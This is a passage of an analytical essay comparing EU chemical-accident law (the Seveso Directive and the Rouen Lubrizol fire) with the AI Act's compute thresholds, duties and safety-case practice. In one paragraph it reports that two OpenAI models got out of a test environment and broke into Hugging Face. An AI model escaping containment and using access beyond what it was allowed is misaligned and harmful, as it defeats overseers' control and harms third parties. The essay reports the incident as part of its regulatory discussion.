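The delay mattered because health experts needed the list to decide what to look for in the smoke and soot. Ineris first had to estimate the composition of the smoke from safety data sheets. Once it had the quantities, it refined its model of where the soot would fall, which helped specialists decide where to take samples. Meanwhile, officials assured people that the smoke was not acutely toxic, but also closed schools and restricted the sale of farm produce. Each measure was defensible, but many residents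 concluded that the authorities were hiding something.

French law already required upper-tier operators to regularly inventory their dangerous substances. An annual maximum is enough to set a site's tier, but firefighters need to know what is in each building at the time of a fire. They also need to be able to open that file when the site's offices are burning or have no power.

After the fire, the Senate inquiry asked prefects about stock inventories at other Seveso sites. In Brittany, more than 90% of operators said they updated their inventory at least daily, but only half could access it from outside the site. In Bourgogne-Franche-Comté, three quarters had daily or real-time information. Operators reported most of these figures themselves, and an existing inventory may still take days to turn into something usable, as Lubrizol's did.

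### Domino effects and the neighbour outside the law

Article 9 of the Directive covers establishments that could make accidents at one another's sites more likely or more serious. The competent authority must identify groups of establishments where this could happen because of their location, proximity and stocks. The operators must then exchange information so that each can take the others' hazards into account in its prevention policy, safety management system and, where it has them, its safety report and internal emergency plan.

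The article would have suited Rouen, but it applies only to groups of establishments, and the authorities did not treat the warehouses as an establishment. Operators in a group must cooperate in informing neighbouring sites outside the Directive, but those sites do not have to give them information in return. An operator must describe such neighbours in its notification as far as details are available. Lubrizol was therefore responsible for considering a fire at the warehouses, and it had an unusually good source of information because it owned much of the stock there. Its danger study still did not consider how a fire could spread between the two sites.

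Both French inquiries proposed new duties for sites like the warehouses. Bonfanti-Dossat and Bonnefoy wanted inspectors to check every declared site immediately next to a Seveso establishment, starting with those that relied on acquired rights. These sites would also have to keep a complete, current inventory ready for the authorities. Chevet and colleagues proposed requiring any site with acquired rights to produce an expert assessment showing that it could continue without significant risk, possibly with a review every ten years. They looked for a comparable right for old sites in European environmental law and found none.

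These proposals would not change the Directive's qualifying quantities. Lowering the quantities would bring many isolated sites that endanger few people under the Directive. It would still have missed most of the oils at Rouen, because the Directive does not count them as flammable. Checking the neighbours of Seveso sites is more precise and needs far fewer inspectors than making 450,000 visits.

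The drawback is that a company's duties would depend on its neighbour. A warehouse could gain obligations because the factory next door had expanded, and lose them if the factory cut its stock of a substance toxic to fish, even though a fire could still spread just as easily. This seems acceptable for an inventory and an inspection, which cost little, but a full safety report would be harder to justify on the same grounds.

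### Reforms and the criminal investigation

Three days before the fire, Guillaume Kasbarian, a member of parliament, gave the prime minister a report on speeding up industrial projects. His proposals included raising the threshold at which warehouses need a full permit. After the fire, the Senate inquiry warned the government against changing thresholds in ways that weakened protection.

The government presented its action plan on 11 February 2020. It included an independent bureau to investigate industrial accidents, like those that already existed for transport, and France set up the bureau at the end of that year. New rules in September 2020 required operators to keep an up-to-date inventory of stored goods and make it available to the authorities. The environment ministry wanted each inspector to carry out 50% more inspections by 2022. The inspectors' representatives doubted that this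 was possible without more staff, and the ministry's own risk-prevention department called the target ambitious.

The criminal investigation has moved slowly and was still open when the French Sénat reviewed the aftermath in 2022. A week after the fire, the Rouen prosecutor passed the case to a specialised unit in Paris because it was so technical. Investigators were to establish where the fire began and whether anyone had endangered lives, caused the fire by deliberately breaching a safety duty, or run a site without following the general rules. Witnesses and alarm records pointed to an area straddling the boundary between the two companies' sites, so it was unclear on which one the fire had started.

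### Inspections across the Union

The Lubrizol site was upper-tier and received more than one inspection a year, so it would have counted favourably in the European inspection statistics. The European Commission's latest four-yearly report, *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), gives the figures for the period that includes the fire.

| Share of sites in the EU | 2015–2018 | 2019–2022 |
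|---|---|---|
| Upper-tier sites inspected at least yearly | 69% | 65% |
| Lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years | 65% | 86% |
| Upper-tier sites whose neighbours actively receive safety information | 91% | 96% |

The other 35% of upper-tier sites came under programmes based on hazard appraisals, but the percentages are approximate because some states counted the same site under both systems. The Commission does not explain the large improvement for lower-tier sites, which is more surprising because the pandemic reduced visits in several countries.

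Authorities tested fewer external emergency plans on time than in the previous period, and 21% were overdue in 2022. Some states said they had not received the information needed for the plans. About 4% of upper-tier sites had neither a plan nor a waiver, unless the states made reporting mistakes.

Over four years, nine states prohibited 67 establishments, or 0.6% of all sites, from operating because their safety measures were seriously deficient. The other eighteen states reported no prohibitions. The low number could mean that serious deficiencies are rare, or that authorities prefer to negotiate. Authorities did not prohibit Buncefield from operating over its missing padlock, or Lubrizol over its unwatched yard, because nobody had recognised how serious these problems were before the accidents.

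### Counting accidents

The European Commission concludes that its data are evidence that the Directive contributes significantly to a low frequency of major accidents. It reports 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022, compared with an average of fewer than 30 a year for 2005 to 2022.

States published 87 events for the four years, of which 62 were major accidents. Another 24 were near misses reported for their technical interest, and one was classed as "other". That makes about 16 major accidents a year, or roughly one for every 700 sites. The figure of 22 a year is too high because it counts all 87 events.

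That looks even better for the Directive, but the count is incomplete because the database leaves out accidents still under investigation. States typically publish a report six months to two years after the event. The database lists 24 major accidents for 2021 and only 6 for 2022. Some of that drop may be real, but it is not safe to rely on. Without 2022, the average rises to about 19 a year.

The report's text and the chart beside it give different casualty figures. The text gives 40 deaths, 39 on the sites and one outside, and 155 injuries. The chart shows 24 deaths (2 in 2019, 7 in 2020, none in 2021 and 15 in 2022) and 96 injuries. Its figure for 2021 cannot be right, because an explosion at a hazardous-waste plant in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people on 27 July that year. The accident was most likely missing from the published data because investigations were still going on. Even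 if the text's total includes those seven deaths, the other nine deaths missing from the chart remain unexplained.

Other figures in the report have similar problems. The text attributes 33 accidents to chemical installations and 29 to refineries and petrochemicals, but no bar in the chart goes above 18. The Commission writes that the number of establishments rose by 168 between 2018 and 2022, but its totals, 10,836 and 11,059, differ by 223. None of these errors hides a disaster, but they make conclusions based on small changes hard to defend.

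#### Whether the tier tracks danger

As in earlier years, most of the published accidents happened at upper-tier sites, which also meet the reporting criteria more easily. The data cannot show whether the lower threshold is set at the right level, because they leave out major accidents at sites below it. If the Rouen warehouses had been a separate site below the thresholds and had burned down with 8,000 tonnes of goods inside, the fire would not have appeared among the major accidents. Comparing sites just above and just below the threshold would require accident records for both groups. BARPI already collects records of accidents at smaller French sites, so part of the data may exist.

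The Rouen case suggests that quantity is useful for a first selection of sites that need closer supervision, but a poor guide to where on a site the danger lies. Lubrizol's tier rightly placed it under closer supervision, but did not direct the operator or the inspectors to the outdoor stores. Under the tier system, two stocks of the same products were also treated very differently, though they were only a few metres apart.

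#### Whether the law reduced accidents

The Commission credits the Seveso legislation with significantly reducing the risk of major accidents, according to CDE Almería's report of its announcement about Poland. This is plausible because operators have removed tanks, as Lubrizol did in Rouen, and such changes can prevent accidents, although databases don't record the accidents that were prevented.

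The accident figures are much weaker support. The Commission's earlier count was 442 major accidents from 2000 to 2018, or about 23 a year, compared with 16 a year for the latest period. But the United Kingdom, which had 8% of the sites, has since left the Union, and the latest reports are incomplete. If accidents occur independently, chance alone can easily raise or lower a four-year count of 62 by 16. That gives a range of about 12 to 20 a year, which includes the figure of 19 for 2019 to 2021.

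Even a clear fall in accidents would not show that the law had caused it. Since 1982, instruments have improved, processes have changed and some production has moved abroad. There is also no reliable European count from before the law, because the law created the duty to report. Comparing states, for instance early and late adopters of a requirement, would be more informative, but with 62 accidents spread over 27 countries, it would need many years of data.

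### Enforcing the law against a state

Poland could be one of the late countries in such a comparison. In November 2026, the Commission announced its decision to take Poland to the EU Court of Justice, more than eleven years after the deadline for states to put the Directive into national law. Two of the faults that CDE Almería lists concern what operators must put in their safety reports and what the public may see of them, both of which also caused trouble at Rouen. These gaps do not prove that Polish plants are less safe, because companies may do more than national law requires.

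In its 2025 report, the Commission also promises to find out why some states still lack emergency plans or fail to inform the public, and to consider proceedings if the causes are structural. An inspector who finds an important breach at a plant has to return within six months, but proceedings against a state can take much longer. In the Polish case, almost five and a half years passed between the first formal letter and the referral to the Court, which has yet to hear the case.

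## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold with mitigation duties attached

The European Union's 2024 AI Act also attaches duties to a fixed quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it is among the most capable models, and its developer must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses. Because the Act is a regulation rather than a directive, gaps in national law like Poland's do not weaken these duties.

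A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks competently. The *provider* is the company that develops the model and offers it on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

### Two thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP have further duties. The two thresholds look much like the Directive's two tiers, although the upper one is 100 times the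 lower, compared with 2.5 times for chlorine and 10 times for petroleum products.

The figures have a different legal effect, however. Under the Directive, a site is upper-tier if it holds 25 tonnes of chlorine. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs in the upper class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is only evidence of these capabilities. A provider can dispute that evidence, and the Commission can find equivalent capabilities in a model that took less compute. The lower figure also only indicates that a model is general-purpose. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

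The Act calls the upper class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

### Counting the operations

For many language models, a simple formula gives the compute of the main training run:

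C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below the upper threshold, but the company must also count the later fine-tuning and any computation it used to generate training text that is not public. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If these steps took another 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption applies.

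A company can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 chips that can each do 989 trillion operations a second would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

The European Commission leaves some compute out of the count toward the threshold, including compute used for safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one, it also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore acquire some of the abilities of a model trained with far more compute and stay well below the threshold.

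Providers may use any estimation method that they judge accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.17 × 10²⁵, above it. The operator of a Seveso site would find it hard to justify so large an error in the amount of chlorine in a tank.

The Act does not add up compute across models. A company with five models at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each has none in the upper class, whereas under Seveso five stocks at 0.9 of their qualifying quantities would add up to 4.5 if they shared a type of hazard. A provider cannot avoid the threshold by training one model in stages, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model.

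### The duties above 10²⁵

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan their use of chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the training compute before the main run begins. The notification is often due before the model exists, much as the notification for a depot is due before construction.

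Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty is as open-ended as the Directive's "all necessary measures". The threshold determines which providers must mitigate risks, and the measures they must take depend on the risks they find.

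These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. By then the AI Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) also lists new bans among the amendments. Neither account mentions a change to the 10²⁵ figure.

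The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Refusing to answer can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

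An incident in July had already tested the reporting duty. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to one report, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union learned of it from a company's blog post. The Commission's guidelines say that providers must report serious cyberattacks related to a model. But in July the Commission had no power to fine anyone for failing to report, and the duty applies only if the model comes under the Act.

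### Arguing a model out of the upper class

A provider can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Suppose a company used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that turned out mediocre because the training data was poor. It could submit test scores far below those of the leading models, along with details of the model's design, data and training. If the model is still in training, the company can submit forecasts.

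The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The further the model is above the threshold, the harder this will be. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

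The European Commission considers "mitigations already or planned to be implemented" unsuitable grounds for taking a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the risks remain and someone has to keep managing them. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents can help a provider comply with Article 55, but it does not exempt the provider from that article. Similarly, under the Seveso Directive, installing a scrubber does not change the tier of a site that stores chlorine.

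Safeguards can be hard to distinguish from properties of the model. If a company removes dangerous chemistry from the training data so that the model never learns it, that looks more like a property, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities. However, the test compares the model with the most advanced ones, so a gap in one subject would probably not be enough.

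This procedure is still more generous than the one in Article 4 of the Directive. The test is whether one company's model has certain capabilities, while the test under Article 4 is whether an accident with a substance is impossible anywhere in the Union. The Commission can also decide by itself, without new legislation.

### The framework and the model report

The closest equivalent to the Seveso safety report is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act itself does not prescribe such a document, and signing the Code is voluntary. Providers who do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act, and the Commission warns them to expect more requests for information.

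The chapter requires two documents. The first is a *framework*, which covers the whole company, like the Directive's prevention policy and safety management system. It describes how the provider assesses risks, who is responsible, and at what levels of risk the provider would add safeguards or hold a model back. The provider must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, and must review it at least once a year.

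The second is a *model report*, which covers one model and is the closer counterpart to a safety report. In it, the provider describes the model and its expected uses, explains how it identified and analysed the risks, gives its test results, and describes its safeguards and their limits. The report must cover four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The provider must then justify releasing the model, with a margin of safety, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

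That last requirement, to state the conditions, makes a writer ask what the argument depends on. It would have been useful at Buncefield, where the safety of Tank 912 depended on a padlock that no one had fitted, but only if the writer had known about the padlock.

Providers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, compared with every five years for a safety report. The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, which the Directive does not require for a safety report. But providers set their own levels of acceptable risk, much as Buncefield's operators chose their own worst case of one burning tank.

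### The two laws side by side

The comparison below rests on the texts of the two laws and the Commission's guidelines, not on a comparison by AI researchers.

| | Seveso Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tonnage of dangerous substances at one establishment | Operations used to train one model |
| Room for rebuttal | None for a single site; legislators can exclude a substance | Provider can show that its model lacks the capabilities |
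| Designation below the line | None | Commission can designate a model |
| Who may change the threshold | Parliament and Council, by a new law | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| Who examines the report | National authority, which also inspects the site | AI Office |
| Power to stop use | State must prohibit use if measures are seriously deficient | Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
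| Siting | Land-use planning | No evident counterpart |

The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The authorities at Rouen had no such power under the Seveso Directive, so the warehouses next to Lubrizol fell outside it, whatever danger they posed. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission must consider, among other things, a model's size, its test results and how many people use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a review if it has new reasons.

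The threshold is also easier to change. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also add other indicators, such as test scores. This flexibility is useful because what a given amount of compute indicates about a model keeps changing, but it gives companies and governments a reason to lobby the Commission about a single number.

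A new upper-tier site has to wait for the authority's conclusions on its safety report, but a provider can release a model without approval. Under the Code, the provider has to send the model report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report. The AI Office may therefore start reading the report when millions of people are already using the model, much as an authority reviews an existing plant's report while the plant is running.

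On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power is weaker than the duty the Directive places on states, which must close a seriously deficient plant, whereas the Commission can choose whether to act. A closed plant also stays closed, but if a provider has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, a recall may stop further distribution while people who have copies can keep running them.

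Seveso's siting rules have no evident counterpart in the AI Act because distance does not protect people from a model. A chlorine leak harms people downwind of the tank, but someone could use a model in a Finnish data centre to help attack a hospital in Spain. The closest equivalent to a safety distance is perhaps a limit on access, such as offering the most capable model only to customers the provider has checked. That limit would be one of the provider's own mitigations rather than a planning authority's decision. No law requires an emergency plan for the people who might be affected.

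### Whether compute behaves like tonnage

The same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, as researchers find better ways to train. A tonne of chlorine, by contrast, is as poisonous as it was in 1982. Legislators have halved the threshold for chlorine since then, but only because they judged the danger differently.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold ninefold in two years. The lower threshold would also cover every less efficiently trained model between those two levels, even if it lacked the ability.

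The legal standard also moves, but in the opposite direction. "High-impact capabilities" are those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed. A new model in 2027 that matched the leading models of 2025 might no longer qualify, although it could do as much harm. The Seveso Directive does not exempt a toxic substance just because more toxic ones have come onto the market.

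The ways of staying below the threshold also differ. A distributor can reduce its stock of ammonia, but a company cannot reduce the compute it has already used to train a model. It can plan a smaller training run, but if it makes up the difference with better methods, the public gets the same capabilities with fewer duties attached. This is closer to selling half the site on paper, which leaves the hazard unchanged, than to installing a smaller tank, which reduces it.

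Training compute may correspond more closely to toxicity than to tonnage, because it gives some indication of what a model can do but not of how much it is used. A model's training compute is the same whether one copy runs in a laboratory or 100 million people use it. The counterpart of tonnage would be the number of users or running copies, which the AI Act considers only when the Commission designates a model.

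### The case for compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the approach. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on them. Compute is also easy to calculate, companies can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as the data centre's owners can check it. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold mostly spares small companies.

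Heim and Koessler accept that tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk. But such tests are harder to do and need a model to test, so they cannot tell a regulator in advance which training runs to watch. Wilson had objected to exempting low-risk chemical sites for nearly the same reason. (The comparison with Wilson is not theirs.)

They argue that compute should trigger notification, testing and closer scrutiny, but should not alone determine which safeguards a company needs. They found the AI Act mostly consistent with this view. Article 55 supports their reading, because a provider that finds little risk in its assessment has little to mitigate.

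Unlike the Act, they would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The scaling laws also describe only the main run. Yet they report that improvements made after that run could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The Act counts the compute spent on those improvements, but that compute is small, so the total still misses most of their effect.

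#### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had oversimplified the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed existing laws. They agreed that better methods would weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

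The best evidence on this came in December 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had supported California's SB 53, a 2025 state law that applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than that. The figure includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

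Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model", and state officials cannot designate it as one. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law relies mainly on disclosure and gives the state no power to recall a model. Like the Directive's quantities, its threshold can change only through new legislation, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

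Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone would miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said relying on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the proposal to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs. Anthropic deserves some credit for arguing for stricter rules on itself, though it can also afford compliance more easily than a newcomer.

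He also said that the lower threshold might bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, where only the European threshold would cover them. So Hooker was right about 10²⁶, which was missing leading models within a year of SB 53 taking effect. The European figure has lasted better, partly because it started ten times lower. This is consistent with Heim and Koessler's view that regulators should update thresholds, but the updates have to come faster than "gradually" suggests.

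backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. If a leading model needs less compute than expected, more clusters are big enough to train one, and an agreement would have to cover them all.

### Other triggers

One alternative is to measure loss directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The Directive, by contrast, lets sites cross its thresholds but imposes duties on those that do. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's idea but saw drawbacks. Loss reflects only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a model could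 become much more dangerous without any change in its loss.

IT之家 reported that McCandlish wanted rules to consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents' actions, and how they divide up their compute. These measures describe a company rather than a single model, so using them in rules would bring the unit of regulation closer to the Directive's establishment, where everything under one operator's control counts together.

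They would make poor thresholds, though, because two companies could measure "how much of the research" AI does in quite different ways, and an outsider would need access to the company to check either answer. Oversight of AI agents is comparable to safety management at a chemical plant, which the Directive requires but does not use to set the site's tier.

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with either test results, to catch the most capable models, or user numbers, to catch the most widely used. Compute would still give early warning, and test results could correct the classification after training. The AI Act already allows this, because the Commission can add indicators and designate models. Whether it works depends on how quickly the AI Office notices a capable model that nobody had to report.

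### What AI researchers take from chemical safety

The clearest borrowing from the chemical industry is the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said that these rules did not make companies examine their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as an alternative.

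Buhl and colleagues discuss safety cases in general, but their account can be extended to the Seveso safety report, since upper-tier operators have to make a similar demonstration. They distinguish a company's safety framework from the safety case for one system, which matches the Code's distinction between the framework and the model report. They also require the safety case to justify the framework itself by explaining why a company that follows its own rules will avoid unacceptable risk, which the Code only partly requires. HOSL's auditors at Buncefield never asked for that kind of justification of its management systems.

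For current models, Buhl and colleagues sketch an "inability argument", in which the developer shows that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This resembles the test in Article 4 of the Directive and has the same advantage, that nobody has to rely on a safeguard. Once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for much more dangerous systems.

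Buhl and colleagues' sketch also treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 1 in 10 million a year, a figure they offer only as an illustration. The traditional Dutch guide value for a chemical plant, extended to 1,000 deaths, would be 1 in a billion a year. That is a hundred times stricter, though the comparison is loose because one limit applies to a plant and the other to an AI system. Chemical engineers can estimate such chances from records of broken pipes and burst tanks, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

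They also report the main criticism of safety cases, that they can create false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence that they do. The AI Office will face the same difficulty in reviewing, with far fewer precedents than the inspectors who had HOSL's report for two years or more.
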